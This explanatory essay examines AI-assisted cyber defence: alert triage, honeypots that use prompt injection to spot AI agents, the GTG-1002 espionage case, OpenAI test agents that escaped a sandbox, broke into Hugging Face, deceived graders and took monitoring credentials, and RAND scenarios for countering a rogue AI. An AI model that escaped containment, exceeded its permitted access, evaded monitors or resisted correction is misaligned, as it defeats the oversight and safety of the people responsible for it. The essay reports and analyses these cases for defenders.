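| Share of alerts that are real | 1% | 32% |
| Hours of human review | 168 | 4.9 |
| Hostile sessions missed | 0.1 | 0.6 |

One analyst can now do the work of 21, but the number of missed sessions has risen from one to about six every ten days (last row). Nobody will notice these extra misses unless people regularly check a sample of the alerts the machine dismissed.

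A second stage this good would beat the results Mittelsteadt and colleagues report. In a simulated exercise, an experimental AI agent called CyberAlly halved the number of alerts that needed human review and cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Halving the workload in the example would still leave 84 hours of review a day. In another controlled test, analysts with AI help finished their investigations 45 to 61% faster and were more accurate. There are few independent tests in real security centres.

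The second stage also brings new kinds of error. A model can misread an attack as harmless and write a convincing explanation of why. If its developers reward it for reducing the number of alerts, it may dismiss too many of them. Attackers can also plant instructions in the data the model reads, known as prompt injection, to make it ignore their activity. And if both stages use similar models, they may miss the same attacks.

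The 95% and 99% in the example are averages, and a clever attacker won't behave like the average one. An attacker who can test many approaches will keep the ones that get through. But a long campaign needs many sessions, and a company that catches one can search the same account for the rest.

### Decoys

A honeypot is a decoy system that looks worth attacking. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any visit is suspicious, and watching it avoids most false alarms. Security researchers have used this approach since at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

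Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, adapted a standard honeypot to pick out AI agents among other intruders. The honeypot imitates a server that accepts remote logins. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, it applies two tests. The first is a prompt injection, which hides instructions to run an unusual command in the text that the server sends to visitors. Ordinary bots can't understand the instructions and people are unlikely to obey them, but an agent built on a language model might do so. The second test measures how quickly the visitor replies, because agents respond much faster than people.

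By early 2026 the honeypot had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 suspected AI agents, three of which had met both tests. That is about one suspected agent in every 1.5 million attempts, so agents were rare even though all of this traffic was suspicious.

The result doesn't show that AI agents were rare elsewhere. Most of the traffic was probably indiscriminate scanning for easy targets, and a group that can afford a good agent may have better targets than an unknown server. The tests also detect only fully autonomous agents that obey the hidden instructions or answer at full speed. As developers train models to resist prompt injection, the first test will miss more agents, including the most capable ones.

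Decoys may be more useful in places a particular offender would want to reach. A rogue AI trying to keep itself running would need computing power, passwords for cloud services or money, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys near these. An AI company could also plant files that look like a model's weights and raise an alarm if any agent touches them. In the largest decoy study the group found, all 120 professional testers who explored a network containing decoys interacted with them, even when the researchers had warned them. But a decoy can't show whether the agent that touched it has a human operator, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues call an unsolved problem. An agent that recognises a decoy could also feed it misleading evidence.

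### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The Claude Code campaign had about thirty targets, but Anthropic, rather than any of them, is credited with finding it. Anthropic made the campaign public in November 2025 and calls the attackers GTG-1002. Claude worked on several targets at once and kept the details of each operation separate. Each victim could see at most the activity on its own network. Anthropic could see activity against all of the targets because the attackers had run the operation through its model.

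Mittelsteadt and colleagues treat this as a weakness in how the attackers organised the campaign, and later attackers have been more careful. Mittelsteadt's group describes one operation in which the attackers used DeepSeek's open-weight model to research their targets and Claude for the more difficult steps, so Anthropic would have seen much less of that attack.

The number of targets is the best available measure of how late Anthropic noticed, because no date is available for the first intrusion. The case is good evidence for monitoring by model companies, but weaker evidence of how much a clever AI detector adds, because Anthropic had such an advantage in what it could see.

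### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 is a better test, because both the victim and the company that ran the agents later described how they discovered the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own agents, which it had been testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents got out of their closed test environment through an internal service that supplied software packages, then reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack, because they expected to find material there that would help them complete the tasks.

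Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. The agents first extracted confidential data from one of its production machines early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so it probably came at least two days after the break-in. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's later estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

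The company's detection system resembles the second stage in the example above. A language model separates real signals from everyday noise in security records, and the connection between several signals revealed the intrusion. This is good evidence that AI triage can catch a capable agent, although it caught this one too late to prevent the theft of data and credentials.

AI also did much of the investigation. Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events, which would have taken a person over 280 hours to review at one minute per event. They used AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. But the investigation relied partly on the attackers' own records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes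 a later timeline in which the company says it recovered the attacking agents' actions from their records on an outside computing service they had used.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It then switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by months, so the AI that investigated the attack was almost certainly less capable than the AI that carried it out. This is evidence that a weaker AI can understand what a more capable hostile one has done. It doesn't show that a weaker AI could have stopped the attack in progress, because reading a nearly complete log afterwards is easier.

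Even with this help, Hugging Face could not work out whose agents they were or which model they used. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that OpenAI had to supply that information. Being unable to identify the attacker could matter a great deal in a more serious attack. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists the loss of confident attribution among the ways AI could undermine deterrence, because the threat of punishment deters attackers only if they think they might be identified.

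OpenAI had the opposite problem. It owned the agents and had plenty of evidence about them, but was slow to understand that evidence. In late May, one of its teams had already seen an agent communicating with other agents through an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes the later events as follows.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
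|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An automatic alert showed scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
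| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had suffered an attack | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of internal identities | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company | They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |

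OpenAI thus recognised its part in the attack nine days after the agents broke into Hugging Face and more than three weeks after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June alert was genuine, and staff had even found the message board. They may have discounted the alert because a hacking test naturally produces activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI admits that its incident-response leaders did not appreciate the message board's significance at the time.

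OpenAI's tools had found much of what mattered before the attack began, and the failure was in deciding how to respond. This weakens the case for putting detection first, or at least for counting an alert as detection. The delay on 19 July also gave agents time, while staff were still investigating, to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. A capable intruder may therefore go on to attack the detector.

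The final identification needed no advanced AI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights when OpenAI asked for credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. Hugging Face had replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers and the same outside account that the agents had used for storage. Comparing these findings showed the companies that they were probably investigating the same attack.

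OpenAI claims that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This monitoring uses AI to read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text that the model writes as it works through a problem. The claim is plausible because OpenAI's review found that the models wrote quite openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders, and that their attempts to tamper with records had not affected the logs the monitors use. In preliminary tests, a separate AI reviewer also flagged most of the dangerous actions in each agent session that OpenAI checked.

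But OpenAI made these tests after it knew what to look for. Testing a monitor on sessions already known to be hostile measures how many it catches, but not how many harmless sessions it would flag. OpenAI publishes no false-alarm rate for the new system, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its staff would face twenty alerts a day or a thousand. Outside scrutiny doesn't provide this information either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, but that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the discovery on 19 and 20 July.

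OpenAI's data suggest that a monitor could raise fewer false alarms by focusing on the agents most likely to cause trouble, such as those that have spent a long time on a task nobody has solved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join these discussions.

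OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. The most serious alerts now go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had this rule been in place, the June alert should have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in, if the system had rated it serious enough. The rule will also pause harmless work when a false alarm takes more than 30 minutes to explain.

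## What a defending AI could do

A police AI that detects a possible attack could repair the defender's software, cut off an intruder on the defender's network, or follow the hostile AI onto other people's machines. These responses differ mostly in how far they reach. The further a response reaches, the more information it requires about the hostile AI, and the more bystanders a mistake can hurt.

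### Repairing flaws

A defending AI can start repairing software flaws before there is an attacker. The best public test of this so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used large language models to find and patch flaws in real projects written in the programming languages C and Java. DARPA (2024) named seven finalists after a semifinal and awarded each $2 million. DARPA had also run an earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which it called the world's first all-machine hacking tournament (DARPA, 2016). A system named Mayhem won it.

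For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%.

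The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them, all in Java programs. Nobody knows how many unplanted flaws they missed, so the 86% applies only to the kinds of flaw that people thought to plant.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per competition task, and compares this with the rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the AI systems look cheaper than they are. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, $152 is the cost of one successful submission, which could be a patch, a demonstration that a flaw exists or an assessment of a bug report. The teams spent about $359,000 on computing and language models, and patched 43 planted and 11 unplanted flaws, which works out to about $6,600 per flaw. That figure is too high, because the seven teams duplicated one another's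 work. An organisation that ran a single system would probably pay between $152 and $6,600 per flaw.

A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Almost four weeks before the Blaster worm appeared in August 2003, Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it exploited, but the worm still spread widely. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak are programmes for securing software that is already in use. The number of flaws they find will matter less than the number of repaired copies people run. Patches also do little against an attack like Storm, which infected computers when their owners opened an attachment.

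### An immune system for networks

If an intruder does get into a network, a defending AI could isolate a machine, cancel a password or restore files from a backup. Researchers have long compared such a system to the body's immune system.

Jeffrey Kephart and his colleagues at IBM worked on an early version in the 1990s. A program on each computer watched for signs of a virus and sent a copy of any suspicious file to an isolated machine. That machine got the virus to infect decoy programs, then compared the infected decoys to work out how to recognise and remove it. It sent the cure to the first customer and then to everyone else. The whole process could run without a human analyst. But it needed a sample, and it depended on the next copy of the virus resembling the last one. Such a resemblance could no longer be relied on with Storm, and it is even less reliable with AI agents.

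Ali Nouri, a former head of the Federation of American Scientists, makes a broader proposal in *To defend against malicious AI* (2025). He calls for "defensive AI" as a third part of US policy, alongside export controls on chips and safeguards built into models. These systems would learn to recognize normal activity and known patterns of attack, and would contain a threat before anyone noticed it. On a power grid, they would look for silent changes to the code at a substation or for odd voltages. In a laboratory that makes DNA to order, they would compare each requested sequence with fragments of known pathogens and halt production if they found a match. Nouri points out that banks already flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and he cites DARPA's contest as evidence that the approach can spread to other fields.

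The bank example is good evidence for speed, but a bank can afford to be wrong. If it blocks an honest payment, the customer is annoyed and tries again. The cost of a false alarm varies a great deal between Nouri's examples, and a simple rule shows why that matters. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, H the harm that an immediate response would prevent, and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding automatically is worthwhile when

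p × H > (1 − p) × C

In the hypothetical company with a million sessions a day, about 1% of the first detector's alerts were real. At that rate, acting on every alert is worthwhile only if a real alert prevents about a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm causes. The second model's check raised the share of real alerts to 32%, which lowers the required ratio to about two to one.

Halting a DNA order easily passes this test, because a false alarm delays one experiment, while a missed pathogen could start an epidemic. Disconnecting a substation may not pass, because a false alarm could itself cause a blackout. An attacker could deliberately cause that blackout by faking the readings that make the system disconnect. The biological comparison fits well, because immune systems can also attack the bodies they protect.

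Responding to an attack also takes more power than detecting one. A detector can work from copies of the logs, but a system that isolates machines and cancels passwords needs administrator rights over much of the network. An intruder who took control of that system would gain those rights. This is a realistic worry now that OpenAI's agents have obtained the credentials for a monitoring tool. Nouri wants developers to harden defensive AI against tampering and to test it as rigorously as other national-security equipment. He also worries about small utilities, schools and local governments, which have few technical staff and would need tools that others have tested.

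### Pursuit on other people's machines

None of this stops an AI that has copied itself onto thousands of strangers' computers. Proposals for stopping one tend to be dramatic. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and he decided to check a few of them.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers only the extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world or is about to, threatens imminent catastrophe, and the US government has to act alone and at short notice. He examines two kinds of AI that the government could release against the rogue AI.

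Digital vermin would be self-copying programs that spread to the same computers as the rogue AI and used up their processing power on useless calculations. Vermeer credits the idea to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. The vermin would need to break into new machines and change themselves fast enough that the rogue AI couldn't clear them out, but they wouldn't need to understand it. Ideally they would also have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, though the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, because people facing catastrophe might reasonably leave the cleanup for later. The vermin would also deprive every legitimate program on those machines of processing power, which could do serious harm if a hospital relied on one of them.

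Hunter/killer AI would be more selective, searching for the rogue AI on infected systems and deleting it. Vermeer lists three requirements: it must be good at breaking into computers, it must be able to beat an adaptable opponent, and it must stay under human control or at least share human aims. He suspects that nobody can meet the last two together, because a hunter with enough independence to win might have too much to control. Hughes used the image of an elephant to describe the same problem eighteen years earlier, in less detail.

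A program that spreads by itself, survives on unfamiliar machines and outwits an intelligent opponent has a good deal of agency. Vermeer's requirements therefore make it hard to believe his description of both inventions as narrow tools whose agency the designers have removed or restricted.

His most hopeful idea is that more computing power might make up for the restrictions on the defending AI. The rogue AI would have to run on stolen machines and fight for each one, while the defending AI could have whole data centres to itself. The idea depends on whether more computing power makes an AI better at this kind of contest. It also assumes that the rogue AI hasn't got into a data centre of its own.

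The other options need no AI:

| Option | How it would work | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw internet routes | The largest network operators stop announcing the paths that data takes between networks | Might work for a time, but most of these operators are probably outside the US, and a capable AI might set up its own routes |
| Shut down the root name servers | Computers lose the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | Easier, since nine of the twelve operators are in the US, but stored copies last about a day and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly |
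| Cut physical connections | Crews disconnect exchange points and undersea cables, starting with the busiest | Probably infeasible, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as private links and satellites |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions high above the ground damage electronics below | Probably not viable |

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the rogue AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

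The numbers are least favourable for the electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong enough field over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions, with time between them for the atmosphere to recover. A metal-sided building without windows would weaken the field tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. If they damaged the power grid more than the rogue AI, people would have weakened their own ability to fight it.

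Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. He considers the AI tools more promising than the others but highly speculative, and thinks the lack of a good remedy makes prevention more important. That seems right for his scenario, but the scenario excludes most of what a government would try first. He sets aside local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, and agrees that they would be better than a pulse when people know where the target is.

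He also suggests combining the options, for example by sending out the hunters first and then shutting down the internet. The order matters more than he implies, because once the network is down, the hunters can't reach new machines and nobody can tell them to stop.

### Reaper and Welchia

Pursuit has a short history, and the first attempt succeeded. In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Creeper displayed a message daring people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote Reaper, which moved through the same network and deleted Creeper.

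Reaper had an easy task because the network was tiny, the two programmers worked for the same company, and Creeper had no defenses. The episode shows that one program can find and delete another, which few people doubted.

Welchia is a more useful precedent. It appeared in August 2003, a week after Blaster, and entered Windows computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and searched for others. Its unknown author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004. Its intended behavior is close to what Vermeer wants from a hunter. But Welchia sent out so many test signals while searching for new machines that it clogged networks, including those of the US Navy and Air Canada. Many administrators considered it at least as harmful as Blaster.

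A better-designed program could have searched with less traffic, so the congestion is not a decisive objection to hunter AI. Another difficulty is that Welchia couldn't tell from outside whether a computer had Blaster, so it broke into clean machines as well. If one machine in a thousand is infected and the hunter has to break in to check, it enters 999 clean machines for every infected one. Better detection would reduce that number.

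The second difficulty is that a competent rogue AI would repair the flaw it used to enter a machine. Welchia could follow Blaster because Blaster hadn't done this. Vermeer notes that his vermin would fail if the rogue AI had protected its machines against them. The hunter would then need a flaw that the rogue AI had overlooked. Repairing flaws therefore conflicts with hunting rogue AIs, because every flaw that a programme like DARPA's removes is one that hunters can no longer use. A government that wanted to keep a flaw open for them would have to leave everyone's computers vulnerable.

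### Whether defence gains as much as attack

The same AI can find flaws for defenders to repair or for attackers to exploit. For example, DARPA released the finalists' systems as open-source software, which attackers can download too. Whether such systems improve security overall depends on which side benefits more.

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that attackers often have a natural advantage. An attacker can concentrate on one weakness, while a defender has to protect many systems, coordinate many people and keep adapting. The paper says the balance depends on the field, who can get hold of a model, how easily people can modify it and how widely it spreads. A community with poor internet access or little technical knowledge may be unable to use AI for its own defence, however capable the AI is.

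The AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gave a reason for more optimism in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They found that growing investment by both sides can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. In their simplest example, a land invasion, two small armies face each other on a long border. The defender has to leave many gaps, so a few more soldiers on each side help the invader to exploit one. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, the invader gains little from further growth.

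Searching for software flaws can follow the same pattern. In a simplified example, a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender search independently, each has the same chance q of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs everything it finds before the attacker can use it. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it, which has probability q(1 − q). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10.

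| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

If AI works like a very large increase in effort on both sides, it could eventually make software much safer, but more dangerous in the meantime. A head start makes a big difference. If attackers reach 50% while the defender is still at 5%, they will almost certainly have a usable flaw. If the defender reaches 90% first, the attackers' chance of having one falls to 40%. This is the best argument for giving defenders early access to a new model, even if open models catch up within months.

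DARPA's results suggest how capable defenders were in 2025. If attackers had run the same seven systems on the same software, they would have found the same 54 planted flaws, including the 11 that the systems failed to patch. At that rate, a program with ten flaws would have about an 85% chance of containing at least one that both sides knew about and no system had patched. A programmer could patch it by hand, so much would depend on whether the software's maintainers had time.

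Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimism assumes that flaws are limited in number and that the defender can repair them. But new software brings new flaws, and plenty of old equipment never gets patched. Their optimism also applies poorly to pursuing a rogue AI, because on a machine the rogue AI has captured, it is the defender and the police have to break in. If heavy investment ends up favouring whoever already controls a machine, it will help the rogue AI keep the machines it has captured.

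### Teaching defenders to attack

Some researchers think a defence that only repairs flaws and watches for attacks will fall behind. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) begin by arguing that AI agents don't need to be experts to change the economics of crime. An attacker who can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost makes money even if most attempts fail.

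The usual safeguards don't stop attackers who run their own models, so the group wants defenders to predict which flaws a real attacker would use by training agents to attack copies of the defenders' systems. Training is practical because a computer can check whether an attack triggers the flaw and reward the agent without a human judge.

DARPA's contest provides some support for this, since the winning team was best at both proving that flaws existed and patching them. DARPA also saw signs that finding a flaw helps a system write the patch in cases where other methods of generating code struggle.

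Zhuo and colleagues want three controls on these agents. Developers would test each version and limit who could use it, and where, according to its abilities. The agents would work only in closed, audited copies of real networks. Developers would put what the agents learned into separate defensive agents, which would look for and repair flaws but not attack anyone.

This was published in February 2026. Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A stricter design might have contained them, but OpenAI is one of the best-resourced AI companies in the world, and it failed at containment, which the other controls depend on. Any government that trains a hunter AI would also need a closed environment to train it in.

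The plan for purely defensive agents is also doubtful. An agent that can explain exactly why a flaw is dangerous already has most of the information an attacker needs. Limits on its tools and access might still stop it from attacking, but anyone who stole the model could run it without those limits.

Zhuo and colleagues answer several objections, including that attackers may find agents too unreliable to use. They reply that criminals adopted phishing kits when those were unreliable too, and that automating even part of an attack changes its cost. The espionage campaign of September 2025 had already shown, before they wrote, that attackers would use agents.

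### Threatening a rogue AI

Police forces and armies prevent many attacks by threatening to respond. Generous and colleagues doubt that this would work on a rogue AI. Deterrence works only if the opponent notices the threat, weighs the consequences and changes course. A powerful AI outside human control might not reason that way. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computers and electricity, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might lose their effect.

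Part of this argument is too hasty, because an AI described as self-preserving has something to lose. But a threat works only if it comes with a promise to hold back when the other side complies. People who have discovered a dangerous AI on the world's networks will want to delete it however well it behaves, and the AI would have good reason to expect this. If it has thousands of copies, losing one is also hardly a punishment. If a person directs the hostile AI, deterrence can still work on that person, provided investigators can identify them.

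Generous and colleagues recommend preparing for deterrence to fail. They want the US to study rogue AI on a machine cut off from every network, and to assemble teams and equipment in advance. Companies train models on public text, which includes published methods for catching malicious AI. Generous and colleagues compare this to handing an enemy the war plans.

### The robot insurgency exercise

Starting in spring 2025, RAND ran four two-hour exercises simulating a crisis of this kind, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). The 50 players took the roles of senior US officials advising the president. About a third were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

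At the start, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents have made no demands, and their motives are unknown.

In the first half, the players most needed to know who was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks immediately if it was a rogue AI, and they could not do both. They therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, and settled on protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Most of these are domestic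 measures that a defender can begin before identifying the attacker.

In the second half, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer examined much the same range, but he wrote the exercise report with three others, so the overlap does not independently confirm his results. The players also lacked a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down all of them, and doubted that the government could coordinate a selective shutdown with the companies that made the machines. Some pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to organise a response.

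Smith and colleagues designed the scenario around a loss of control, so it is not evidence of how likely one is. They also did not test whether the missing capabilities would have helped, though they plan further exercises in which players will have some of them. The wish list still shows how little was ready in 2025. In every run, at least some players thought the country would need its own defensive AI and wanted a plan for developing it quickly during the attack. They would have been building it on networks that the rogue AI might already control.

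## A single guardian over all other AI

The players in RAND's exercise wanted to develop a defensive AI in the middle of an attack. Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) had proposed one that would already be watching the whole world when trouble started. This "AI Nanny" would hold back dangerous technology for a limited time, while people worked out how to reach the Singularity safely. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines far smarter than people begin to change the world faster than anyone can follow.

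Goertzel didn't much like his own idea. He described himself as a rebel who hates bosses, and he compared the Nanny to government, which he also found offensive but thought people needed. He asked for serious analysis of the idea and hadn't decided that anyone should build it.

### What the Nanny would be

The Nanny would be an AGI "somewhat above the human level". It would have access to surveillance systems online and in the physical world, control a huge force of robots, and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. Goertzel put it roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes, which is a much larger gap than "somewhat" suggests and would probably leave humans unable to check its work.

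It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best serve a set of built-in goals:

- not to change these goals
- not to alter its own intelligence rapidly
- to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods
- to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
- not to do things with results that a strong majority of people would oppose, if they knew in advance
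- to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals

Goertzel picked 200 years for convenience. If people still didn't know how to bring about a good Singularity by then, he thought they could launch the Nanny again.

Besides policing hostile AI, this guardian would hold back dangerous biology and nanotechnology and run much of the economy.

### The five premises

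Goertzel rests his case on five premises:

1. Nobody can realistically halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
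5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

The fifth is a value judgement, as Goertzel points out, so evidence can't settle it. He thinks the other four are likely but not certain.

Goertzel argued against a halt because he expected China and Russia to see an opportunity and carry on if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. That is convincing about technology as a whole, but governments can also restrain one technology at a time, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which asks how civilisation could survive a very dangerous invention, recommends slowing the riskiest technologies and speeding up protective ones. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay criticising Bostrom, questions whether we have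 to assume that technological development will continue at all. The premise that development will continue is therefore weaker for any single technology than for all of them together, and Goertzel's argument depends on it being true of the particular technologies his Nanny would guard against.

Bostrom illustrates the growing power of small groups with a thought experiment in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His critic replies that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, which is true but may not help much. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city even at great personal sacrifice, and one in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. He guesses that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk from such a technology by only 5 or 10%, because just one of them might be enough if the weapon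 were powerful enough.

Real nuclear weapons are a counterexample to the premise. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, Bostrom counts only nine states that have them, and no terrorist group is known to have had one. The premise fits AI better, because by 2026 an attempt at a long simulated cyberattack with an open-weight model cost little more than a dollar.

The premise about monitoring conflicts with Goertzel's reply to critics who said the Nanny's surveillance would be too hard to build. He answered that surveillance technology was advancing very fast and that everyone might soon be able to see what everyone else was doing. Bostrom also thinks that states are quickly getting better at monitoring their citizens, although encryption makes the trend less clear online. If so, people will be able to see more but may lack the ability to interpret it. Capable AI could interpret it for them,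 but it doesn't need command of the world's robots to do that.

People who reject the value judgement would have no reason to retire the guardian. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) argues that humankind should refrain from building superintelligent machines, and someone who agreed might want that restraint to last. Goertzel's own position was less firm by the following year. His journal paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) describes a Nanny that might delay the Singularity or forestall it "eternally". He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AIs have given up trying.

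Even if all five premises are true, they don't establish that building a Nanny is a good idea, because they leave out how much harm the Nanny itself might do. Goertzel knows this matters, since he says the question is whether a Nanny is better than the alternatives. But to answer it he would need some estimate of how likely a Nanny is to go wrong, and he doesn't give one.

### The objections and his replies

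Critics told Goertzel that a Nanny would require a world government. He more or less agreed, saying that either one party would install it without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today. He found both conceivable and thought the world was moving towards unity "in fits and starts".

Installing a Nanny unilaterally looks dangerous. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* recommends that the US warn that it will retaliate against any rival's destabilising AI project, especially one that aims for superintelligence. An AI with surveillance of the whole planet and an army of robots would surely count as destabilising. If other powers took the same view, the attempt could start the kind of war it was supposed to prevent.

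The cooperative route has a poor record. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear weapons might destroy them, yet Bostrom notes that decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He sees much less progress towards effective global government than towards better surveillance. Goertzel's reply shows that a Nanny is politically possible, but not that it is likely.

A more technical objection is that nobody can specify the goals precisely, so the Nanny might come to interpret them in a way its builders never intended. Goertzel calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution. His partial solution is to give the Nanny the goal of staying open to the possibility that it has misinterpreted its goals, but he concedes that it might misinterpret that goal too.

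Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument that every moral theory so far would have undesirable consequences if a superintelligent machine put it into practice. For example, a machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains to give them preferences that are easy to satisfy. Goertzel's list has similar gaps. A Nanny that must not act against a strong majority could first persuade the majority to agree with it, and one that must abolish involuntary death could persuade dying people to consent to death. The goal of open-mindedness would help if the Nanny were unsure what its builders meant, but much less if it were confident and wrong.

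People might also find that the goals themselves were a mistake, and the Nanny's resistance to changing them would then be a serious problem. Its open-mindedness wouldn't help, because that applies only to misreadings of the goals. Suppose the builders tell the Nanny to hold off superintelligence for 200 years, but discover after 20 that they can already make a safe one. The Nanny would still make everybody wait, because it has read its instructions correctly. Goertzel accepted this example and recommended patience, since life under a good Nanny would be pleasant. He replied only "Oops" when he considered what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the launch.

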